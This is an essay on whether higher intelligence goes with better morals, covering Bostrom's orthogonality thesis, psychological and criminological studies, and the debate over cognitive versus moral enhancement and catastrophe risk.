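In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom calls his claim the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals are like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. "More or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, for example, and a being that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

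The thesis fits David Hume's account of motivation, in which people use reason to learn about facts and consequences but get their goals from desire. On this account, a manager who learns that the leak will poison a village has learned a fact, and whether he acts on it depends on what he already cares about.

Immanuel Kant held that any rational being can recognise the moral law and act on it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a similar view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that reason allows people to see that, from an impartial standpoint, their own good matters no more than anyone else's. They think people reached this belief by reasoning, because evolution doesn't easily explain it. Concern for distant strangers does little to help people leave descendants. A critic can reply that someone might accept this argument and still not care about the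 impartial standpoint.

Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Singer is right, because a mind might plan very well without understanding morality. But if "intelligence" included moral understanding, the thesis would be false by definition. IQ tests measure something closer to what Bostrom means by intelligence, since they contain no questions about what a person ought to want.

A correlation between intelligence and good conduct in humans can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what kinds of minds are possible. Suppose everyone with an IQ above 130 were kind. Their kindness might come from their human brains and upbringings, and a mind built differently could still be clever and cruel. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a 2012 forum post, makes this objection to drawing conclusions about aliens or AI systems from research on students.

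A single case can refute the claim that intelligence guarantees decency. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Hermann Göring scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141. But such cases don't show how often high intelligence and immorality occur together. Enhanced people would be human, so the usual relationship between intelligence and morality in humans is better evidence about them than what is possible for minds in general.

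### Moral reasoning

Psychologists have mostly studied moral insight by giving people moral dilemmas and scoring the reasons they offer. *Combining excellence and ethics* (Tirri, 2010), a review of this research, reports that high-ability students did better than average students on tests of moral judgement. Tirri adds that morality also includes sensitivity, motivation and character, and that critics of these tests doubt that good reasoning necessarily leads to good behaviour.

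*Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a more recent survey in the *Journal of Intelligence*, finds contradictory results and many weak studies. Researchers often compared children in programmes for the gifted with other children, without making clear what kind of gift the programmes had selected for. A 2022 Spanish study of 44 children used a professional's judgement instead of an intelligence test. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) did test the intelligence of 129 German children aged six to eight, and asked them about stories in which a child stole sweets, picked on someone, hid another child's property or refused to share. They found no correlation between intelligence and the children's moral reasoning. This study is better evidence, but it covers only young children, and its intelligence test measured only one kind of reasoning.

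High scores on dilemma tests may also partly reflect verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) studied gifted adolescents who took the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rate and rank considerations relevant to a dilemma. They concluded that verbal ability could account for most of what the test measured.

*Intelligence and Moral Development* draws on the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of basic moral rules, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "keep your promise". People of normal ability can learn these rules, so extra intelligence probably adds little to knowing them. It could help more with deciding when breaking a rule would prevent a greater harm, or with working out how a tax or a vaccine policy would affect millions of people. Dilemma tests hardly measure this kind of insight, although it matters for the common good.

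Higher cognitive ability may even go with weaker moral feelings. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports two studies with 1,320 people in total. According to *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025), the more able participants showed weaker support for all the moral values measured. This contradicts the idea that more intelligent people hold stronger moral values, but it doesn't show that they behave worse. Someone who thinks the importance of loyalty or fairness depends on the circumstances might rate these values lower than someone who always endorses them, and still treat people just as well.

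Moral philosophers are a useful test of how far good reasoning changes conduct, since they reason about ethics for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not detectably less likely to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal, so their views seem to have had little effect on their diet.

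### Arguing for one's own side

Jefferson and colleagues conceded that greater intelligence can serve people's biases. When Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments on both sides of a public issue, those with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but not more for the other side.

Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people use their ability selectively. They gave 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. With the cream, 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, and without it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients improved with the cream, but the proportion who improved was lower (75% against 84%), so the cream appeared to do harm. People who were good with numbers usually worked this out. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effects of a handgun ban on crime. In this version, numerate people did much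 better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results, so it is uncertain whether ability makes people more biased. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on the tendency to favour one's own side and concluded that it has very little relation to intelligence.

Igor Grossmann and his colleagues study wise reasoning, a skill that includes recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise. They find that it is only weakly related to intelligence. Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, but the gap disappeared when they thought about their own problem as an outsider would.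 The participants who took the outsider's view were no more intelligent than the others, so at least some failures of wisdom come from how people use their intelligence, and a 40-point rise in IQ wouldn't necessarily correct them.

### Cooperation

The best experimental evidence that intelligence improves conduct comes from games played for money. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

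Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran such games with 792 people. Participants first took a reasoning test. In the main experiments, the researchers used the scores to split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and each group played two days later. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units a round, and mutual defection paid 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gained 2 units immediately, but if both players then defected for the rest of the game, the defector lost 23 units in each later round, an average total of 69.

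Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to 80–90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group. Much of the difference arose because players in the lower-scoring group more often defected after both players had cooperated, giving up a larger later gain for a small immediate one.

These results are good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate, but several details suggest that the more able players were not more generous:

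- When the chance of another round fell to 50%, so that cooperation had less time to pay off, rates were low and similar in both groups, apart from one session.
- The groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.
- The more able players punished defection at least as readily as the others.
- In two other games, where defecting brought no immediate gain, the groups coordinated about equally well in the end.

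More able players mostly seem to have been better at following their own long-term interest. This could still help others a great deal. Proto and colleagues estimate that a person of the same ability earned about 3 units less per round in a lower-scoring group. In mixed groups, the earnings of more and less able players converged, so the more able don't seem to have been exploiting their partners. But firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are also cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense, and greater patience would help them do so.

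*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compares 36 prisoner's dilemma experiments that American universities ran between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score. This comparison is weaker evidence than Proto and colleagues' experiment, because universities with high scores may also have richer students or a different culture. *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, a blog post, uses Jones's result to answer writers who suspect that intelligence helps defectors more than cooperators, since defecting takes deception. The result is evidence against that suspicion for repeated games, but not for a one-time fraud against a stranger.

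Burks and colleagues (2009) had trainee truck drivers play a game that they had no reason to expect to repeat. One player chose how much money to send to another, who then chose how much to send back. Drivers with greater cognitive ability sent more, and they returned more to people who had trusted them but less to people who hadn't. Since they couldn't expect a future reward for returning money, the larger returns are some evidence of a willingness to repay trust that goes beyond self-interest.

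*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that people can also cooperate less when they know each other's intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell because more able players trusted less able partners less. In a game where the two players preferred different outcomes, more able players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the difference in payoffs was small, but gave way when it was larger. If people knew who was enhanced, enhanced people might therefore cooperate with others less than Proto and colleagues' earlier results suggest.

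### Violent crime

Crime records capture serious conduct outside the laboratory. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the military intelligence tests of 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975 to their convictions up to 2009. Men with a violent conviction scored about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly 10 IQ points, lower on average.

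The men's families might explain the difference. A violent or neglectful home could both lower a boy's test score and make him more aggressive. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. Their probit model assumes that each man has an underlying tendency to be convicted and that these tendencies follow a normal curve. Each step up the nine-point intelligence scale, worth about 7.5 IQ points, was associated with a tendency 0.19 standard deviations lower across all men, but only 0.10 lower when comparing full brothers.

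Full brothers in the study had, on average, a 6.6% chance of a violent conviction. For a man with that chance, 15 more IQ points would reduce it to about 3% if the whole association were causal, or to about 4.4% based on the figure from brothers.

Some of the drop from 0.19 to 0.10 comes from errors in the test, which distort comparisons between brothers more than comparisons between unrelated men. But test errors alone should have lowered the coefficient only to between 0.14 and 0.17, so upbringing probably explains part of the association. More than half of the association remains when brothers are compared.

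The association that remains when brothers are compared might not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers can differ in self-control as well as ability, and if poor self-control goes with low test scores, comparing brothers doesn't remove its influence. Frisell and colleagues also think it likely that less able offenders are easier to catch and do worse under interrogation. Their data omit fraud, price-fixing and other non-violent crimes, and intelligence is an advantage in some of these.

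For *Criminal Genius* (2016), James Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, many of them members of a high-IQ society. They admitted to more offences than a comparison group did. They were volunteers reporting on themselves, so they may have been unusually candid or unusually rebellious. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that the Swedish trend holds for all crimes and at every level of ability.

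### Callous people

If intelligence made people care more about others, callous people should be less common among the highly intelligent. Psychologists measure callousness partly through three traits called the dark triad: narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or remorse). O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between these traits and general mental ability. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019), in a larger review that included other antisocial traits, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. Even if intelligence caused all of that correlation, a gain of 45 IQ points would lower psychopathic traits by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

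The evidence indicates that intelligence makes people neither more malicious nor kinder. Most of it comes from questionnaires, though, and an intelligent manipulator may know which answers to avoid.

Some people with brain injuries have normal intelligence but lack normal moral motives, which also suggests that concern for others depends on something besides general intelligence. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes research by Anderson and colleagues (1999) on people whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal intelligence and language but never properly learned social and moral rules. They stole from shops and behaved in sexually aggressive ways, and punishment had little effect on them. Such cases are rare, and they don't show how extra intelligence would affect someone with a healthy brain.

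### Sternberg's adaptive intelligence

Robert Sternberg thinks the problem is how psychologists define intelligence. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019), he notes that nearly all definitions mention adapting to the environment. Yet people with high general intelligence have built nuclear weapons, overused antibiotics until they stopped working, and campaigned against vaccines. He asks in what sense a species that ruins its own habitat is intelligent.

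Sternberg proposes a different concept, *adaptive intelligence*, which people use to solve present problems and anticipate future ones, for the benefit of others and later generations as well as themselves. It has four parts: creative skills to produce ideas, analytical skills to check them, practical skills to carry them out, and wisdom to direct them towards a common good. Sternberg defines wisdom as balancing one's own interests against other people's and larger ones, over the short and long term, guided by ethical values. Someone who invents a profitable industrial process and earns a promotion has acted intelligently in the ordinary sense, but Sternberg says the inventor has not been adaptively intelligent if the process pollutes the environment.

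This makes it true by definition that adaptively intelligent people serve the common good, but the original worry remains. Suppose two chemists have the same IQ, and one designs a vaccine while the other designs a poison. Most people would say they differ in their motives, and Sternberg would say they differ in adaptive intelligence, but the second chemist is just as dangerous either way. An embryo-screening company that selects for IQ also can't promise more adaptive intelligence, because its score predicts performance on reasoning tests. Sternberg grants that if intelligence means general intelligence, critics may be largely right to blame climate change on greed or short-term thinking instead of a lack of intelligence.

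Defining intelligence by its results causes a further problem. The American engineer Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they were safer for households than the toxic gases then in use. Scientists did not work out that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, 30 years after his death. It would be odd if that discovery had made Midgley less intelligent. Sternberg can partly avoid this problem because he proposes to score his tests on how people reason, not on what results. In one question, 100 people taking a new diet supplement have lost an average of 21 pounds, and the test-taker has to advise a firm that may invest in it. Test-takers do well if they ask about side effects, addiction and the risk to children. The questions are sensible, but raters have to judge whether an answer serves the common good, and Sternberg accepts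 that the scores are only as good as the raters.

The concept of wisdom is more useful as advice about what to aim for. If wisdom and general intelligence are separate, anyone who wants the benefits of both has to work on both. Sternberg says that schools can teach analytical, creative, practical and wisdom-based skills, and that doing so has improved pupils' achievement. That improvement is not evidence that the pupils behave better, though.

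Sternberg's later terms imply more directly that great ability and bad aims can go together. Sternberg (2023) defines *toxic giftedness* as giftedness that people use for negative or harmful ends. The term covers leaders who intend harm or cause it inadvertently, and gifted followers who look after themselves at others' expense. He also distinguishes transformational giftedness, which people use to change the world for the better, from transactional giftedness. *Sternberg's transformational and transactional giftedness* (Mendaglio) traces the pair to a theory of leadership in which transactional leaders act from self-interest. People with pseudo-transformational giftedness claim to serve the common good while serving themselves.

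*A Theory of Moral Giftedness* (2026) applies these distinctions to morality. It defines moral giftedness as a highly superior level of the knowledge, abilities and attitudes that people need to apply universal principles of right and wrong to personal and social problems. Including attitudes is an improvement, because a person could know the principles and not care about them. But the definition leaves open who decides what the universal principles are. It also leaves open how to identify pseudo-transformational people, who have a strong incentive to fake the right attitudes and would presumably do it better if they were more intelligent.

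A related article, *In an Upside-Down World* (2025), describes "transcendent giftedness", a high form of character, as a choice rather than a genetic trait. If so, no one could select embryos for it. But a choice can depend partly on temperament. Frisell and colleagues note that violent criminality is heritable, so genes may well affect how easily a person makes good choices.

### People above the present range

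Some of the measured benefits have little room to grow. In Frisell and colleagues' model, only about 1% of men in the top intelligence category (an IQ of roughly 126 or more) had a violent conviction, so raising their IQs to 190 could at best prevent the convictions of that 1%. Proto and colleagues' higher-scoring group already cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Most of the participants were university students, so even the lower-scoring group was probably above the national average in intelligence. The gains in conduct that these studies support would come mainly from raising the intelligence of people of low or average ability.

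We can reasonably expect enhanced people to make fewer mistakes in pursuing their own long-term interests, and to cooperate with others when it benefits them. But cooperation might no longer benefit them. The players in Proto and colleagues' games had equal power, and those who defected soon suffered for it. A person far more capable than everyone else might have less to fear from retaliation. Hume described this problem in 1751, when he imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to retaliate against us. He thought our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. If he was right about how people behave, enhanced people's treatment of ordinary people would depend on how much they cared about them.

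Research on naturally intelligent people may also be a poor guide to how people with enhanced intelligence would act. They might be raised differently, and the enhancement method itself might change their character, for example if selecting for intelligence also lowered agreeableness.

The most cautious forecast is that enhanced people would have motives like everyone else's. They would have human emotions and attachments, so the orthogonality thesis gives no particular reason to expect them to have strange goals. But if intelligence is almost unrelated to callousness, a treatment that raised only intelligence would leave callous people about as common as before. If one person in 100 is severely callous today, a million randomly chosen people raised to an IQ of 190 would include about 10,000 who are severely callous.

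## Does greater intelligence without better morals make catastrophe more likely?

For most of history, a clever and callous person could do only limited damage alone, and even a tyrant needed an army. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that science is changing this, and that cognitive enhancement could speed up the change. They first argued this in a 2008 paper on "the perils of cognitive enhancement". But Savulescu has also argued that people have a moral obligation to provide enhancements that make lives go significantly better.

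### The argument, premise by premise

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress puts the means of mass destruction into more and more hands.
3. In a very large population, at least a few people will want to use them.
4. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress.
5. Cognitive enhancement therefore makes catastrophe more likely, unless moral enhancement makes people less willing to cause it.
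6. Nobody yet knows how to enhance people's morals on the scale required, so finding out is urgent.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) use driving to defend the first premise. Almost any driver in a city could kill several people today by steering into a crowd. Most drivers will never have a chance to save as many, because other people would have to be in danger at a moment when the driver could help. They accept that someone in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the best charities. But this is possible only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the charities. For a fair comparison, they say, we should imagine that there were no laws against killing and that agencies offered to kill people as cheaply as charities save them.

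Persson and Savulescu also compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand but falls if one is removed. They argue that someone who kills a person takes away all the good in the rest of that person's life, while someone who saves a life provides only one of the many things the person needs to go on living. They conclude that saving a life does less good than killing does harm. This doesn't fit their own definition of a benefit, which is making someone better off than they would otherwise have been. If a swimmer would have drowned without a lifeguard, the lifeguard's benefit to her is the rest of her life, which is also what a murderer would have taken.

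Killing people is easier than saving them, because opportunities to kill are more common and an attacker has to succeed only once, while the people protecting a city have to stop every attack. But this difference matters only if someone wants to do harm. Very few drivers steer into crowds, though it would be easy to do, and scientists have saved an enormous number of lives even though saving lives is harder.

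The second premise is partly historical. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to threaten the whole world. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century "perhaps millions" of people will gain comparable power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or attacks on computer systems. They call the worst case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

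The third premise requires only a tiny minority of people willing to kill on a large scale, and such people have existed. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had recruited science graduates, tried to make biological weapons. Its members sprayed anthrax in Tokyo but killed no one because they used a harmless strain. In 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin on the city's underground and killed more than a dozen people. They had money and the will to kill thousands, so their lack of technical skill probably saved many lives. More intelligent members might have killed more people, although the cult's haste and disorganisation also contributed to its failures.

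The fourth premise doesn't require the enhanced people to be dangerous. An enhanced biologist of good character might invent a cheap way to design viruses, and a much less able person might misuse it ten years later. Giving enhancement only to people of good character would therefore remove only part of the danger.

### What Persson and Savulescu conclude about cognitive enhancement

Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that the risk of catastrophe is a reason against supporting cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. They also acknowledged reasons in its favour and didn't try to settle which side was stronger, so their conclusion was weaker than the call for a halt that critics often attribute to them. They insisted that if research into cognitive enhancement continues, research into moral enhancement must accompany it.

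Elsewhere in the same paper, they go further. They call the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole" and expect enhancement to make it worse, in a passage quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the balance of benefit and harm is unsettled, so critics had some excuse for reading the paper as a case for slowing down.

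In their 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu say they meant that scientific progress was worse *in one respect*. In another paper they had gone further, suggesting that technological development became bad all things considered about half a century earlier, when it first made Ultimate Harm possible, and would stay bad until people could handle that power responsibly. But they deny that anyone should therefore put cognitive enhancement on hold, and ask why we can't have both cognitive and moral enhancement. They argue that the weapons already exist, and that scientists may need enhanced abilities to find a means of moral enhancement in time.

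Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) applies the argument to ordinary people as well as a malign minority. They think that human morality evolved in small groups, so people care most about those near them and too little about strangers and future generations. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020), their argument covers deliberately destructive inventions, such as nuclear weapons, and harms from apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The book denies that liberal democracy could overcome these deficiencies. A sardonic post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), remarks that Persson and Savulescu luckily don't seem to have the deficiencies themselves. Bertrand Russell made a similar point when he wrote that physiologists would have to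 inject themselves with benevolence first.

This wider argument is a less direct case against cognitive enhancement. The climate can warm without anyone being malicious, and one person's emissions make almost no difference. Greater intelligence might well help by making clean energy cheaper, even if nobody became more generous. Persson and Savulescu later concentrated on individuals. *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017) argues that people have a duty to try to develop and use safe, cost-effective means, including biomedical ones, of becoming more likely to do what they ought to do.

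### How very small risks add up

A simple calculation shows why a tiny minority might matter so much. Suppose that everyone who is able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one in any given year, and that they all act independently. These numbers are invented. If *N* people have the ability, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)*ᴺ*

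| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 1.0% | 39% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 99.3% |

The average time until the first catastrophe would be about 1,000 years if a million people were able to cause one, and about ten years if 100 million were. This drop comes only from the larger number of capable people, since no one has become more malicious.

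The one-in-a-billion figure could be the product of three other figures, which are also invented. Perhaps one capable person in a million wants to cause mass death, one in a hundred of those people makes an attempt in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Moral enhancement would mainly reduce the first number, policing the second, and vaccines and other defences the third.

The calculation also suggests how effective moral enhancement would have to be. If cognitive enhancement raised the number of capable people from 1 million to 100 million, moral enhancement would have to reform 99% of those who want to kill just to keep the risk at 0.1% a year. A treatment that always worked but reached only nine in ten of the capable people would leave 10 million untreated and a risk of 1% a year. The real risk would probably be higher, because people who want to kill are unlikely to volunteer.

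The model leaves out defence. If enhanced scientists also made each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, the risk with 100 million capable people would fall back to 0.1%. Defences do improve. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu cited Ebola as a virus with no practical civilian vaccine, but American and European regulators approved one in 2019. Yet a defence against one danger can make another worse. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

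Detection is missing too. Persson and Savulescu note that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from abusing their power over many people's lives. A plot with several members is also hard to keep secret. If each of five accomplices has a 20% chance of telling the police, the plot stays secret only about a third of the time. The worry is that better technology would let one person do what used to take five, leaving no accomplice who could tell the police.

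Finally, people don't act independently. Suppose that a violent ideology has a one-in-ten chance of spreading in any given year, and that people attempt a catastrophe only in years when it spreads, but are then ten times as likely to do so as usual. The average risk per person is still one in a billion. With 100 million capable people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the chance of two or more rises from 0.5% to 2.6%. Several attacks at once would be much harder to contain. Correlated behaviour is also more dangerous if a catastrophe requires many experts to work together, since people acting independently would rarely all want the same terrible thing.

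In this model, the danger grows if many more people gain the power to cause a catastrophe and defence and detection do not improve to match, even though almost everyone is harmless. Persson and Savulescu have good reasons to fear that many more people will gain this power, but they have not shown that defence and detection would fail to keep up if the defenders were also more intelligent.

### The cost of waiting

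The philosopher John Harris thinks more intelligent defenders are the best protection available. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2011) argues that a great many people would die while the world waited for moral enhancement. Scientists would have to invent it, everyone would have to receive it, and finding out whether it worked would take even longer. Cognitive enhancement could have helped to prevent deaths from disease and accidents during that time, for example by keeping pilots, long-distance drivers and emergency medical staff more alert.

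Persson and Savulescu can reply that they never asked anyone to wait, but suppose someone did. If cognitive enhancement would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a 20-year delay would mean 20 million more deaths. If it would also raise the yearly risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, then with 8 billion people alive the expected loss would be 8 million lives a year, eight times as many as medicine would save. The expected loss would equal the lives saved at an added risk of about one in 8,000 a year, or at a much smaller risk if future people count. These numbers are invented, but they show that Harris can't make his case from the daily death toll alone. He also has to show that cognitive enhancement would not add even a small risk of extinction, or that it would remove at least as much risk as it added.

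Harris points to dangers that involve no malice, such as asteroids, new diseases, climate change and negligence, which he thinks are at least as likely as evil to cause a disaster. Better science, unlike better morals, might help us deflect an asteroid. He also argues that moral enhancement wouldn't solve the problem Persson and Savulescu describe. They fear that very few malevolent people could cause a catastrophe, yet they expect moral enhancement only to reduce malevolence, so a few such people would remain.

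Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous. They claim that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger from weapons of mass destruction, but not that it would be sufficient. This answers the objection that they ignored other threats, but not the objection that a few malevolent people would remain. If a few are enough to cause a catastrophe, then reducing their number delays it, and safety still depends on defence and detection.

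Harris also thinks that reasoning is a kind of moral improvement. He regards science and education as the only proven form of moral enhancement so far, and argues that people can overcome racism, for example, by learning that it rests on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but doubt that it removes hostile reactions to outsiders, which can return when resources are scarce. They cite the massacres of the 1990s in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. They also point out that Harris himself calls people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Someone who knows what is right but doesn't do it needs stronger motivation, which more knowledge may not supply. The American ethicists who condemned eating meat but apparently ate about as much of it as other professors are a small example.

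The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), argues that immoral behaviour already has devastating consequences, apart from the threat of something worse. If moral enhancement worked, people would also die each year for lack of it.

### Which enhancement would have to come first?

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that Persson and Savulescu face a dilemma because biomedical moral enhancement would itself be a scientific achievement. If scientists continue with cognitive enhancement, they add to the knowledge that a malign minority could misuse, but if they stop, they may never discover how to enhance people's morals. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, combine this with Harris's complaint about delay, arguing that Persson and Savulescu's proposal would hold back moral enhancement as well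 as lifesaving medicine.

Persson and Savulescu answer that research can pursue cognitive and moral enhancement at once, using some of the added cognitive ability to develop moral enhancement. *The current debate* finds that their separate 2011 reply to Fenton left this dilemma unanswered, and proposes developing a combined cognitive and moral enhancement. Either approach resolves the logical difficulty, but cognitive enhancement might still work decades before moral enhancement does, and the years in between would be the most dangerous.

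Whether this gap is worth accepting depends on how much cognitive enhancement would shorten the wait for an effective moral treatment that ended the danger, and how much it would raise the yearly risk of catastrophe until then. Suppose that without cognitive enhancement the wait would be 40 years, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk would be about 4%. If cognitive enhancement halved the wait but doubled the yearly risk, the total would still be about 4%. If it halved the wait and raised the yearly risk tenfold, the total would be about 18%. Cognitive enhancement makes this period safer only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk, and nobody has good estimates of either.

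Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of scientific progress. By her account, they compare it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and say it would be "almost crazy" to play. If a person with $100,000 played for a $10,000 prize, their expected loss would be $1,000 and their expected gain only $200. Fenton objects that the gain from science isn't small, because it could enormously improve the lives of the many people who live with disease, disability or failing crops.

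She adds that refusing enhancement might itself be fatal. Enhanced scientists might find ways to reverse climate change, enhanced economists might persuade "brighter politicians" to back alternative energy, and without them the damage might become irreparable. Her example is weaker than it looks, because climate change is partly a failure to agree on who should pay, and she gives no reason to think that people couldn't solve it without enhancement. But she is right that concern for survival can also support enhancement. Persson and Savulescu defend giving special weight to even very small risks of catastrophe. If they give that weight to the risks of enhancing people, they must also give it to the risks of not enhancing them.

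Fenton suggests that Persson and Savulescu's argument treats intelligence as having a best level, above which more of it puts people in danger. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test would then be to ask whether, if raising intelligence is dangerous, lowering it would make the world safer. Persson and Savulescu reasonably answer that nuclear weapons already exist and there is almost no chance of undoing that knowledge, so a less intelligent population would have the same weapons and be less able to manage them. This explains why the present level might be safer than a lower one, but it also suggests that some extra intelligence would help.

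### Can anyone separate the two kinds of enhancement?

Persson and Savulescu assume that a treatment could improve thinking without improving morals. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon doubt that these are separate aims. They accept that knowing what is right doesn't make people do it. Their argument is instead about what it means for someone's mind to become better.

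They say that an enhancement counts as cognitive if it aims at cognitive flourishing, which involves more than collecting facts. Their example is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he neglects his friends and can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his intellectual life is going badly because he lacks wisdom. They argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, because people can't live well without knowing how to, and most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wicked person can't be wise. If so, enhancing someone's mind in this sense also improves them morally.

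Moral enhancement would also be partly cognitive. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, which involve emotions such as sympathy, gratitude and anger. Many philosophers think that emotions contain judgements. Martha Nussbaum holds that to be angry with someone is to judge that they have wronged you. A treatment that made people angry only at real injustices would therefore have to improve their judgement.

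Even if this is right about ideal enhancement, a real treatment might not aim at flourishing. A broader definition of cognitive enhancement, like Robert Sternberg's redefinition of intelligence, wouldn't make people selected only for their test scores any safer. Two goods can also overlap in theory while people get one without the other in practice. Healthy eating involves enjoying food, for example, but plenty of people enjoy food that harms them.

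Carter and Gordon's practical criticism is more persuasive. Persson and Savulescu say that moral enhancement research should accompany cognitive enhancement research, but it is unclear how much would be enough, or how to classify a treatment that affects both morals and cognition, such as a drug that improves self-control. Carter and Gordon propose ignoring the labels and asking whether each treatment would make people treat each other better or worse, in which circumstances, and whether it would increase the risk that someone creates or uses a destructive technology. Persson and Savulescu could accept these questions, and their argument is a reason to think that a treatment that raised only IQ would increase that risk.

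### Minds that differ more from one another

Cognitive enhancement might cause trouble even if nobody intended harm. Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, expect that widespread enhancement would make people's minds more varied, since one person might choose a better memory and another longer concentration. This variety could help teams, which can solve more problems if their members think differently. But people find it hard to cooperate with others who are very unlike them. Gyngell and Easteal suggest that moral enhancement could help people work together across these differences, so that society gets more of the benefits of cognitive enhancement with fewer drawbacks.

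This is a reason to develop both kinds of enhancement together, as Persson and Savulescu recommend, but it doesn't depend on terrorists or doomsday weapons. Some support for the concern comes from the games in which more able players cooperated less once they knew their partners were less able.

The prediction of greater diversity could be wrong. If most parents chose embryos using the same company's polygenic score, their children might become more alike in some respects. This has its own danger, because people who think alike tend to miss the same mistakes. People who think differently would be more likely to notice one another's errors but might trust one another less. Ordinary institutions, such as schools where different children learn together, could also encourage cooperation without altering people's moral psychology.

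### More capable but not wiser

Persson and Savulescu's first premise can support the opposite conclusion, that enhancing intelligence would favour good over harm. If harm is easy, people who want to cause great harm need fewer new ideas than people who want to do great good. Persson and Savulescu observe that spreading an infection takes less medical knowledge than developing a vaccine. Greater intelligence helps most where a lack of ideas holds people back, so it might help the people who make vaccines more than the people who spread disease.

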